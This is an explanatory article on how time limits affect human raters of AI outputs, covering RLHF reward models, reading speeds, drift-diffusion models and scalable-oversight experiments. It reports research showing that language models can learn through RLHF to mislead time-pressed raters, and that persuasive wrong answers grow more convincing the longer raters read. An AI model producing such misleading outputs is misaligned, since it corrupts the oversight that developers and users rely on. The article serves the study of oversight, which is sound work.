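# Time limits, effort and the speed–accuracy trade-off in human evaluation of AI outputs

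## What human raters do and why their time matters

Human raters read what an AI system has produced and record a judgment about it, such as whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. AI companies use these judgments to train their systems and to measure how good they are. Raters have limited time, attention and pay, and these limits affect how often they judge correctly. Faster decisions tend to be less accurate when skill and difficulty stay the same, a tendency called the speed–accuracy trade-off. AI systems write far faster than people read, so anyone who organises rating work has to choose between many quick judgments and fewer careful ones.

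### How people rate AI outputs

A rater reads a series of items and gives a verdict on each. An item contains a prompt, which is the question or instruction given to the AI system, and one or more of the system's outputs. For a single output, the verdict may be a score from one to five, or simply "correct" or "incorrect". For two or more outputs to the same prompt, it is usually a comparison, in which the rater picks the best one.

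*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on a family of chat models, describes how its raters compared answers. The rater wrote a prompt, and two variants of the model each answered it. The rater then had to choose the better answer and record how much better it was, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Meta preferred this two-way choice to more elaborate schemes mainly because it let the company collect a wider variety of prompts.

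Other designs take more of the rater's time. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes an interface that shows raters a user's search query, the candidate answers, a model-written analysis of what the user wanted, and a set of reference notes. Raters score each answer separately on criteria such as factual grounding and safety, then rank the answers side by side. The extra material gives them a better basis for judging the answers, but it takes time to read.

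Most of this work is paid and goes through intermediaries. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes companies that buy comparisons from data vendors, who recruit and manage the raters. A small contract costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and buyers often throw out much of the early batches because the quality is poor. Ordinary users also supply judgments when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two answers in a chat window.

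### Training and testing

The first use of ratings is training. A company rarely trains its AI system directly on human verdicts, because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. It trains a reward model instead: a second model that takes a prompt and an output and predicts, as a single number, how well raters would like it. The standard formula, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives it, turns two such numbers into a probability:

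$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two outputs, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each output a 50% chance of being preferred by raters. If the first output scores one point higher, its chance is about 73%.

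Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices more probable. The adjustment is the same whether or not the rater chose well, so a rater who picks the worse answer in a hurry lowers the better answer's score. A single mistake among a million comparisons has little effect, but when many raters share a habit, the reward model learns it as if it were a preference. Lambert lists several such habits, including favoring longer answers and answers that agree with the user. The company then trains the AI system to produce outputs with high reward scores, so a rater's judgment of one item influences many outputs that no rater ever sees.

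Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The first is the quality developers want, which careful experts without a time limit could establish. The second is an individual rater's verdict under time constraints. The third is the reward model's imitation of that verdict, which the AI system trains on. Errors can enter both when the rater judges quality and when the reward model imitates the rater, and time limits affect the rater's judgement.

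The other use of ratings is testing. A company can average the ratings of many outputs and compare the result with that of an older version or a competitor. Google described this use in December 2024, after reports that contractors rating its Gemini model had been instructed not to skip prompts outside their expertise. It said that ratings did not directly affect its algorithms, but that in aggregate they helped it measure how well its systems worked (Engadget, *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, 2024).

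Averaging over many ratings removes some kinds of error but not others. Suppose careful readers prefer system A to system B 70% of the time, and raters guess at random on a fifth of the items. The measured preference is then 66% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%), so system A still wins, but by a smaller margin. If hurried raters instead lean towards whichever system writes more confidently, collecting more ratings will not correct the result.

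### Accuracy, gold labels and the false positive rate

Researchers measure raters' accuracy by comparing their verdicts with a gold label, the answer that the researchers treat as correct. Wen and colleagues took their gold labels from two existing datasets. For questions about long reading passages, three to five people working without a time limit had decided which choice was correct. For programming problems, a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, about 34 per problem, which people had also written without a time limit. Gold labels therefore usually take human time to produce too, and much more per item than an ordinary rating.

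To illustrate the measures, imagine that a rater checks 100 answers, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong according to the gold labels. The rater accepts 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones.

- Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label: 54 correct answers accepted plus 28 wrong answers rejected, so 82%.
- The error rate is the remainder, 18%.
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepted as correct: 12 out of 40, or 30%.

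The false positive rate has to be considered separately because accuracy depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. If a better AI system produces another 100 answers and 95 are correct, a rater who accepts them all unread has an accuracy of 95% and a false positive rate of 100%. As AI systems improve, such raters can appear increasingly accurate while still accepting every wrong answer.

For comparisons, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the rater picks the output that the gold label marks as better. As Lambert points out, the winning answer need only be better than the alternative, so it may still be wrong. Many prompts, such as requests for a poem or advice, have no agreed gold label, so researchers measure how often raters agree with each other instead. Agreement is informative but does not measure accuracy, since two rushed raters may agree because both chose the longer answer.

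### Time allowed, time spent, time paid for, and effort

A phrase like "three minutes per answer" can refer to several different quantities, all of which appear in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. In the programming part, ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged whether AI-written programs were correct, and they could run the programs on tests they wrote themselves.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the programming experiment |
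|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | The time limit: the most that the timer permits on an item | 10 minutes per program |
| Time spent | The judging time: minutes that the rater actually uses | 540 or 558 seconds on average, depending on which version of the AI system wrote the program |
| Time paid for | The minutes that the pay covers | None as such: $1 to $9 per verdict, depending on correctness and stated confidence |
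| Effort | The attention and work that the rater puts in | Number and variety of the tests that raters wrote |

The raters used nine minutes or slightly more of the ten allowed. In the other half of the experiment, raters had three minutes to answer questions about a long passage and used all three. When everyone uses the full time, time spent doesn't show how long they would have continued or how hard they worked. The number of tests is a better measure of effort, though it also misses careful thinking that a rater doesn't write down.

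Commercial raters may not be paid for all the time they spend on a task. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a freelance communications expert who rated for a leading AI laboratory through a talent broker. The client sharply cut the time allotted to each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. This is one anonymous worker's account and cannot show how common the practice is, but a rater working under those terms has an incentive to stop early. Payment by the item and payment by the hour affect that incentive differently.

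Instructions can also limit effort, even without a time limit. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* (2023) reports on a Bloomberg investigation into the people who rated Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Some had as little as three minutes per response. In its guidelines, Google also told them to grade some answers from current knowledge or a quick web search, and told them that a "rigorous fact check" was unnecessary. One training example concerned doses of a blood pressure drug. A rater who followed those guidelines would have checked little even with an hour, so a longer time limit alone would not have improved accuracy much.

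### How long reading takes

A rater has to at least read each item. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. Textbooks often quote 300 words a minute, which Brysbaert traces to a handful of studies that used short or easy texts and, in one case, tested ten students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

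A modest comparison has a prompt of 50 words and two answers of 400 words each, 850 words in all. At 238 words a minute, one reading takes about 3.6 minutes. The table gives the same calculation for other items and for reading speeds at the slow and fast ends of the normal range.

| Item | Words | Minutes at 175 words a minute | Minutes at 238 | Minutes at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and one answer | 450 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
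| Prompt and two answers | 850 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Prompt and four answers | 1,650 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 5.5 |

These are minimum times for a proper reading and are probably too low for most rating work. Brysbaert counted only reading for comprehension or pleasure and excluded studies of proofreading and of study for fact retrieval, which are closer to what a rater does. The participants were mostly university students, who tend to read faster than other adults, and people who read English as a second language are slower. The 3.6 minutes also don't include time to look up a fact, return to the first answer after finishing the second, or decide on a rating.

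A rater who judges the 850-word item after one minute has therefore skimmed it or skipped part of it. The reading passages in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were much longer, averaging about 5,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so such a passage has some 3,750 words and takes almost 16 minutes to read. Raters had at most three minutes, so they had to search the passage for relevant parts, guided partly by the AI system's own argument.

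Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for *Llama 2*, with answers that averaged 234 tokens. Two answers of that length come to about 350 words, or a minute and a half of reading. Reading every pair once would take about 35,000 hours, or some seventeen years of full-time work for one person, not counting the time spent writing prompts or verifying claims. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats the collection of ratings as a problem of experimental design, in which a developer with a limited budget must choose which comparisons to pay for and which raters to use.

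### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) framed the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) stressed systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Limited time and limited skill are related, since a person can sometimes make up for a lack of skill by taking longer, which a short time limit prevents. Most proposals try to use human time more efficiently. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments instead of doing the whole task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses another approach, which splits a hard task into parts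 that people can check and combines their verdicts. In both cases a person still has to read something and decide, so the arguments or parts must be short and honest enough to judge in the time available. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

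## Models of the speed–accuracy trade-off

Reading times set a minimum for a careful rating, but they do not measure how much accuracy a further minute adds. Psychologists have studied that question for more than a century, using judgments far simpler than a comparison of two AI answers. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014), a review of the field, describes a 1911 experiment in which Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer. When he sorted the responses by how long they took, accuracy varied systematically with time. Later researchers produced a curve that describes how accuracy grows with time, and a model of the process behind it.

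### Measuring the trade-off

Suppose one rater is right on 80% of items after two minutes on each, and another is right on 85% after four. This doesn't show who is the better judge, because the first rater might reach 90% in four minutes. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* makes this point about laboratory tasks: people choose how to balance speed against accuracy, so neither measure alone reveals their ability. Researchers address this by having the same people do the same task at several speeds.

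In the response-deadline method, a researcher first lets people work at their own pace to measure the range of their response times. The researcher then picks deadlines that extend beyond that range and runs a block of trials at each, with a tone or message whenever a response is late. Three deadlines are enough to fit a curve, and five to eight are common. Deadlines that are too short make people guess, and very long ones have no effect on responses.

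Accuracy usually starts at chance, climbs steeply and then flattens. Wickelgren, a psychologist who reviewed the method in 1977, described this shape with a formula that is still in common use:

$$d'(t) = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-\beta(t-\delta)}\right) \quad \text{for } t > \delta$$

Here $t$ is the time since the item appeared, and $d'$ ("d-prime") measures how well a person tells two kinds of item apart, such as correct and wrong answers. It is the gap between the average evidence that the two kinds produce, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For a rater with no leaning towards accepting or rejecting, accuracy is $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A $d'$ of 0 means guessing, and a $d'$ of 2 gives 84% accuracy. The formula has three parameters:

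- $\delta$, the intercept, is the time that passes before the rater has any useful evidence. Until then $d'$ is zero.
- $\beta$, the rate, sets how quickly accuracy grows. The remaining distance to the ceiling halves every $0.69/\beta$ minutes.
- $\lambda$, the asymptote, is the ceiling itself: the $d'$ that the rater would reach with unlimited time.

For an imaginary rater with $\delta = 1$ minute, $\beta = 0.5$ per minute and $\lambda = 2$, the curve gives these values:

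| Minutes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d'$ | 0 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1.73 | 1.96 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 65% | 74% | 81% | 84% |

The second minute adds fifteen percentage points, and the four minutes after the fifth add three.

A whole speed–accuracy curve can show differences between people that a single point would miss. Heitz and Engle asked people to identify the middle letter in strings such as HHSHH, under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On these conflicting strings, people with high and low working memory capacity (the amount they can hold in mind at once) had the same intercept and the same asymptote, but the high-capacity group's accuracy rose faster. The low-capacity group was therefore less accurate at intermediate deadlines but caught up when given enough time. Similarly, a rater who is slow but knowledgeable gains a lot from a longer time limit, whereas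 one who lacks the knowledge to judge the item has a low $\lambda$ and gains little.

People who know their deadline can plan for it. To prevent this, some researchers use a response signal, a cue to answer immediately that comes at an unpredictable moment. Dambacher and Hübner compared deadlines and response signals using the same people and the same task. Heitz describes the results as surprisingly similar, with somewhat lower accuracy under the signal. Raters of AI outputs normally know their time limit in advance, so the deadline method is closer to their situation.

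### The drift-diffusion model

Wickelgren's curve describes the result of a judgment, and the drift-diffusion model supplies a mechanism for it. The model descends from a method for deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting as few units as possible. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, traces the method to Barnard and Wald, who developed it independently during the Second World War. After each unit, the inspector updates the ratio of the probability of the results so far if the batch is good to their probability if it is bad. The inspector stops once the ratio passes an upper or lower limit. No other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

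The drift-diffusion model, which Ratcliff applied to human choices in 1978, is a continuous version of this procedure. For a rater choosing the better of two answers, it works as follows.

1. The evidence, $x$, starts at 0, midway between the two answers.
2. As the rater works, $x$ moves towards the better answer at an average rate $v$, called the drift, while random noise pushes it up and down. Easy items and skilled raters have a higher drift.
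3. The rater chooses the better answer if $x$ reaches $+a$, and the worse one if it reaches $-a$. The boundary $a$ is the amount of evidence that the rater demands before committing.
4. Anything other than deciding, such as loading the item or pressing a button, adds a fixed amount of time.

In symbols, each short interval $dt$ changes the evidence by

$$dx = v\,dt + dW$$

where $dW$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $dt$. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting accuracy and mean decision time in this form:

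$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 and levels off at 1. When the drift is zero, the mean time is $a^2$, because noise alone eventually carries the evidence to a boundary.

Take an item with $v = 0.5$ and time in minutes. After one minute the evidence has moved 0.5 towards the better answer on average, but with a standard deviation of 1, so noise still dominates. Raters who demand more evidence get these results:

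| Boundary $a$ | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.9 minutes |
| 2 | 88% | 3.0 minutes |
| 3 | 95% | 5.4 minutes |

Raising the boundary from 1 to 2 increases accuracy by fifteen percentage points and takes about two more minutes. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds seven points and takes slightly longer. The gain looks steadier in odds, the ratio of right verdicts to wrong ones. For this item, each further two minutes or so multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, found that the logarithm of the odds rose linearly with reaction time across a wide variety of tasks, which fits the model well.

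The trade-off appears only when difficulty stays fixed. A rater who keeps the boundary at 1 takes 0.8 minutes over an easy item with $v = 1$ and is right 88% of the time. On a hard item with $v = 0.25$, the same rater takes 1.0 minute and is right 62% of the time. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, confirmed this pattern in experiments on the direction of moving dots, where stronger motion made responses both faster and more accurate, in the proportions the formulas predict. When ratings cover a mix of easy and hard items, slower verdicts can therefore be less accurate, even if every rater would do better with more time. If difficulty and boundary are both constant, the simple model predicts no relation between how long a verdict took and whether it was right, as *Fast and slow errors* explains.

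Raters can also save time by guessing on some items and working carefully on the rest. In 1966 Ollman proposed that the whole trade-off came from such a mixture. Swensson later found that people did mix guesses with careful responses, but that accuracy on hard discriminations still varied with time after he excluded the guesses. In the example above, a rater who works to a boundary of 3 on half the items and guesses instantly on the others averages 2.7 minutes and 73% accuracy. Lowering the boundary to about 1.9 on every item takes the same time and gives 87%. Guessing is therefore the less accurate way to save time, at least when items are equally hard.

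The accuracy formula has the same form as the formula a reward model uses to predict raters' choices. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the drift-diffusion model reduces to that formula if response times are ignored. The gap between the two reward scores then corresponds to $2av$, which depends on the raters' boundary as well as on the outputs. For the pair in the table, the reward model would learn a gap of 3 points from careful raters with a boundary of 3, but a gap of 1 from hurried raters with a boundary of 1.

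### Judging to a fixed deadline

In the version described so far, raters stop when they have seen enough. At the other extreme, a timer stops everyone at the same moment, and the rater picks whichever answer the evidence favors. Without boundaries, the evidence at time $t$ has mean $vt$ and variance $t$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{t}$. The rater is right when the evidence is above zero, which happens with probability

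$$P(\text{correct at } t) = \Phi\left(\frac{vt}{\sqrt{t}}\right) = \Phi(v\sqrt{t})$$

With $v = 0.5$, deadlines of 1, 4 and 9 minutes give accuracies of 69%, 84% and 93%. The strength of the evidence relative to the noise grows with the square root of time, so a rater needs four times as long to double it.

The inspection result above implies that raters who choose when to stop need less time on average for the same accuracy. In this example the saving is large:

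| Accuracy | Average minutes if the rater chooses when to stop | Minutes needed under a fixed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 88% | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 95% | 5.4 | 11.2 |

Raters who choose how long to spend on each item finish quickly when the evidence is clear and spend more time on unclear cases. Most real time limits allow only part of this freedom, since a rater can submit early but cannot go past the limit. A strict limit on each item, unlike a limit on a whole batch, prevents raters from using time saved on clear items for unclear ones.

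### The boundary that pays best

Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, tested whether people choose the boundary that earns them most per unit of time. If each correct choice earns one unit and a wrong one earns nothing, the reward rate is

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{E[T] + T_0}$$

where $T_0$ is all the time per item that does not go into deciding, including any wait for the next item. With a low boundary people lose money through errors, and with a high one they lose it through slowness. Exactly one boundary is best, the one that satisfies

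$$e^{2av} - 1 = 2v^2\left(T_0 - \frac{a}{v}\right)$$

If a rater with $v = 0.5$ spends a fixed two minutes per item on opening it, reading the prompt and recording the verdict, the best boundary is 0.44, giving about twelve seconds of deciding and 61% accuracy. If the fixed time is ten minutes, the best boundary is 1.5, giving 1.9 minutes of deciding and 82% accuracy. A longer fixed time makes more careful decisions worthwhile, but Bogacz and colleagues calculate that the best deciding time never exceeds about a fifth of the fixed time, however easy or hard the task.

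A rater on a piece rate, a fixed payment for each completed item, usually earns the same for a wrong verdict as for a right one. Accuracy then drops out of the calculation, and the rater earns most with a boundary of zero, by guessing at once. The best boundary changes again if a wrong verdict costs as much as a right one earns. For the rater with two minutes of fixed time, the three schemes compare as follows:

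| Payment per item | Best boundary | Accuracy | Deciding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every verdict | 0 | 50% | none |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.44 | 61% | 0.2 minutes |
| 1 if right, −1 if wrong | 1.32 | 79% | 1.5 minutes |

*Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* points out that someone maximizing reward should decide quickly when the signal is either very clear or absent, and should gather the most evidence when it is in between. Raters paid by results therefore have a reason to give up on the items that are hardest to judge.

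In the first of two experiments, Bogacz and colleagues had 20 adults judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, with only 11% of the dots moving together. Participants earned one cent per correct choice in seven-minute blocks, and the highest earner won $100. When the researchers lengthened the wait between trials from half a second to two seconds, people made fewer errors, as the theory predicts. But on average they were slower and more accurate than the reward-maximizing boundary required. Only the top-earning 30–50% of participants matched all the predictions. The others may have valued accuracy for its own sake or misjudged time.

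This is mildly encouraging for rating work, since it suggests that many people rush less than the pay would justify. But participants heard a beep after every correct response, so they could learn how often they erred, and raters of AI outputs seldom get such feedback. The fixed seven-minute block also differs from a batch with a set number of items, although *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* found that people came at least as close to the optimum with a fixed number of trials.

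### From moving dots to AI outputs

Almost all of this evidence comes from very fast decisions. In the first experiment of the study of fixed trial numbers, mean response times were between 0.76 and 0.88 seconds. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* excluded responses longer than five seconds, on the grounds that the person had probably stopped paying attention. A rater who spends three minutes on a comparison takes about 200 times as long as a typical participant.

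Researchers have rarely fitted the model to slower judgments. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* describes very fast binary choices as the model's typical use and cites, as a contrast, a study by Lerche and Voss whose task took several seconds per trial, which is still far less than several minutes. Echenique and colleagues apply the model to people comparing AI outputs, but they tested their method on simulated data and on choices between payments at different dates. They note that the standard datasets of AI comparisons do not record response times, which a direct test would need. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) warn in *ResponseRank* that response times, even when recorded, also reflect the individual rater's speed and the complexity of the task.

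A more basic difficulty is that evidence from reading arrives unevenly. The model's constant drift depends on every second being equally informative, as it is with moving dots. A rater checking a ten-step calculation may read six correct steps, learn little about whether the answer is right, and then find the error in the seventh. If each step takes a minute to check and a single error is equally likely to be in any step, the chance of finding it is one in ten after one minute, four in ten after four, and nine in ten after nine.

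Accuracy in this example is 55%, 70% and 95% at those times, compared with 69%, 84% and 93% from the fixed-deadline formula with $v = 0.5$. It rises by the same amount each minute until the check is complete. The rater never rejects a correct calculation, so every error is a false positive, whereas a drift-diffusion rater with no initial leaning errs equally in both directions.

Raters can also sometimes settle a case by checking one key step, such as running a program on an input it is likely to mishandle. A rater who starts with that check may be nearly certain after a minute, while one who reads from the top learns almost nothing in the same time. How much a rater learns in a minute then depends mostly on what they choose to check, and the drift-diffusion model does not represent that choice.

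Time pressure may also change how raters read, as well as how soon they stop. Heitz reports that brain recordings, including his own from monkeys, show that speed pressure affects perception as well as the final decision. A rater who starts skimming has in effect changed the drift. For these reasons, the formulas are best for rough reasoning about rating work, such as why greater accuracy usually takes more time and why pay affects when people stop. The minutes in the tables illustrate the model and are not estimates for real raters.

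### When more time produces firmer errors

Laboratory researchers usually choose stimuli whose evidence favors the correct response, so errors come from noise, which averages out over time. An AI output can contain misleading evidence. A wrong answer may include plausible citations, correctly used technical vocabulary and fluent explanations, so that it looks better with each paragraph. In the model, the drift then has the wrong sign.

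With $v = -0.5$ and a boundary of 2, accuracy is $1/(1 + e^{2})$, or 12%. The mean decision time is 3.0 minutes, the same as for an honest item with $v = 0.5$, so judging times would not reveal the problem. Raters who demand more evidence do worse, with accuracy falling from 27% at a boundary of 1 to 5% at a boundary of 3. A fixed deadline has the same effect, as the table shows for a batch in which a fifth of the items mislead.

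| Deadline | Accuracy on honest items ($v = 0.5$) | Accuracy on misleading items ($v = -0.5$) | Accuracy on the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 69% | 31% | 61% |
| 4 minutes | 84% | 16% | 70% |
| 9 minutes | 93% | 7% | 76% |

Overall accuracy rises with time, but raters become steadily worse on the misleading items, so the remaining errors are increasingly concentrated in the most persuasive wrong answers. The last column alone does not show this. Accuracy on the batch can never exceed 80%, because with unlimited time raters judge the honest items correctly and the misleading ones incorrectly. This is one way to get a ceiling like Wickelgren's $\lambda$. The extended model that Bogacz and colleagues describe, in which drift varies randomly from trial to trial, has a ceiling for the same reason, since the drift is negative on some trials.

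More time can still help if the rater uses it to collect a different kind of evidence. Suppose a rater reads a misleading answer for four minutes at a drift of −0.5, then starts checking its claims against an independent source at a drift of +1. With no boundary, accuracy is 16% at four minutes, 50% at six and 84% at nine. A rater with a boundary of 2 would usually have accepted the answer before the checking began.

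## Time limits as a substitute for a more capable AI system

Raters can catch a misleading answer by checking it against an independent source. Scalable oversight methods are meant for cases where raters cannot do this. These methods are hard to test because, if an AI system knows more than any available person, nobody can tell whether a method led raters to the right verdict. Researchers therefore test the methods on problems that people can already solve and put the raters at a disadvantage, for example by limiting their time.

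### Keeping an answer key

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues set out the reasoning in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They built on sandwiching, a design Cotra proposed in 2021 in which an AI system is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the system without expert help, and the experts mark the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training, and no access to a doctor or a textbook, would try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and clinicians would then check how well they did. If non-experts learned to succeed at the first attempt on many different tasks, the method might still work when no expert could mark the results.

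Bowman and colleagues simplified this design in two ways. Their participants could only chat with the AI system, not retrain it, and they used multiple-choice tests with published answers instead of experts. They needed tests on which careful people do badly alone and the AI system is useful but often wrong. Specialist exam questions already meet these conditions, but most educated adults can pass a reading test if they have time to read the text. A time limit makes the reading test hard enough, and people who read without a limit can still supply the answer key.

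### The QuALITY dataset

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built the reading test, *QuALITY*, to find out whether AI systems could understand long documents. It has 6,737 four-choice questions on 381 texts. Most of the texts are science fiction stories, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. The texts average 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks), or roughly 3,900 words. Wen and colleagues later took their long passages from the same dataset.

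Freelance writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it. The questions had to be unambiguous and to draw on several parts of the text. Pang and colleagues then had crowdworkers from a single pool of 45 answer each question under two conditions.

In the timed condition, five people answered each question. They first read the question and its four options, without the text, for as long as they liked. When they pressed a button, the text appeared for 40 seconds, in which they could skim it or search for keywords. The text then disappeared and they had five more seconds to choose, which gives the "45 seconds" mentioned in descriptions of the dataset. An average reader covers about 160 words in 40 seconds, or 4% of the text. In the untimed condition, three to five people read the whole text and answered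 all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. People in both conditions earned a bonus for each correct answer.

Timed raters chose the right answer 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Untimed raters agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time, although their own votes had helped to set it. For a more independent estimate, Pang and colleagues had three new untimed raters answer each of 367 of the questions and took the majority answer, which was right 93.5% of the time.

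They labeled a question HARD if most of the five timed raters got it wrong. About half the questions (49.9%) were HARD, and the untimed majority was right on 89.1% of them, compared with 97.0% of the rest. The label is noisy, because if every question had been equally hard, with each rater having a 48.2% chance of success, luck alone would have put about 53% of them in the HARD group. The gap in untimed accuracy suggests that the groups do differ, but also that some HARD questions are difficult or debatable even for people who have read everything.

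Timed raters' accuracy also improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search. A time limit may therefore handicap raters less after they have worked under it for weeks.

### Five minutes with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues gave their participants five minutes per QuALITY question, enough to read a little under a third of an average text. They saw the text, the question, a five-point confidence scale and a chat window with a 52-billion-parameter language model that had the whole text in its context. The clock started when the participant opened the question, and the interface submitted the current choice when time ran out.

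For comparison, other participants answered questions from MMLU, a benchmark that draws on practice tests for high-school, university and professional exams. They had no time limit but lacked specialist knowledge. In each task, five participants answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. They saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Raters who supervise an AI system on truly uncertain questions don't get this feedback.

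In the table, "combined" means that the researchers merged the four participants' answers into one, giving more weight to confident answers. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over five confidence levels. For example, if people say they are 80% sure of a set of answers and get 70% of them right, the error for that set is 10.

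| Condition | QuALITY, 5 minutes: accuracy | Calibration error | MMLU, untimed: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 48.6% | 17 | 57.2% | 6 |
| People alone, combined | 50.0% | 15 | 66.0% | 10 |
| Assistant alone, simple prompt | 59.2% | 7 | 57.2% | 6 |
| Assistant alone, best prompting method | 66.9% | 17 | 65.6% | 16 |
| Person with assistant | 76.8% | 7 | 75.4% | 12 |
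| People with assistant, combined | 86.0% | 11 | 78.0% | 18 |
| Published estimate for experts or untimed readers | 93.5% | – | 90.0% | – |

On both tasks, people working with the assistant did better than people or the assistant alone. The result is encouraging, but it is based on four people per task, and the 90% figure for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of experts would score.

Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each task for performing too well, which left four. On QuALITY, the excluded person scored 89% without the assistant, close to the 91% of individual untimed readers. The researchers could not rule out cheating but thought that this person was an unusually fast reader whom the five-minute limit hardly hindered. With this person included, average unassisted accuracy would have been about 57%. How much a time limit hinders someone thus depends on the reader as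 well as on the number of minutes.

Accuracy also depends on the procedure. Participants working alone with five minutes scored 48.6%, about the same as the 48.2% that Pang and colleagues' raters scored with 45 seconds. But Pang's raters read the question before the clock started and earned money for correct answers, while the participants with five minutes did neither. The similar scores therefore don't show that the extra time was useless.

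### Missing information and missing concepts

One advantage of a time limit is that ordinary readers can produce the answer key in an hour, so researchers don't have to find specialists or wonder whether the specialists are right. Researchers can also adjust the handicap by adding or removing minutes, whereas they cannot adjust how much chemistry a participant knows. The hurried rater's position also resembles the one that worries researchers, because the AI system has taken in material that the rater has not, it is sometimes wrong, and the rater must decide how far to trust it.

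The argument against using time limits as a substitute for a more capable AI system is that a hurried rater lacks information, which more time would provide, whereas a rater whom the AI system outmatches may lack concepts. More time may not help with that, since someone who has never studied statistics can read a flawed statistical argument ten times without seeing the flaw.

A rater who is out of their depth has a lower ceiling on Wickelgren's curve than one who is only short of time. The imaginary rater whose curve appeared earlier reached 74% accuracy after three minutes and 84% with unlimited time. Suppose a second rater never gets above 74%, even with unlimited time. If the first rater has a three-minute limit, both score 74%, and an experiment that records only accuracy would not distinguish them. But an assistant that points to the relevant paragraph could raise the hurried rater to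 84% by saving reading time. It would do little for the second rater, who may have already found the paragraph and not understood it. A test with hurried raters would make the assistant look more useful than it would be to people who are out of their depth.

The results in the table fit this concern. The assistant raised individual accuracy by 28 points on QuALITY and by 18 on MMLU, and the participants' notes suggest why. On QuALITY, they checked its answers by asking it for a quotation and looking it up, or by searching the text for a distinctive word from the answer. On MMLU, they had nothing to look up and sometimes accepted false claims because they sounded plausible.

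The results of pooling participants' answers suggest the same thing. Without the assistant, pooling raised accuracy on MMLU from 57% to 66%, presumably because different people knew different things, but hardly helped on QuALITY. With the assistant, pooling raised accuracy on QuALITY from 77% to 86% but added less than three points on MMLU, as expected if participants had believed the same false statements. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because there were so few participants and the two tests were quite different.

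Hurried raters may also know better what they are missing than raters who lack expertise, because people know when they have skipped two-thirds of a story but may not notice when they lack a concept. Without the assistant, QuALITY participants were underconfident, with average confidence of 38% and accuracy of 49%, while MMLU participants were well calibrated, at 54% and 57%. With the assistant, QuALITY participants were well calibrated, at 75% and 77%, while MMLU participants became overconfident, at 80% and 75%.

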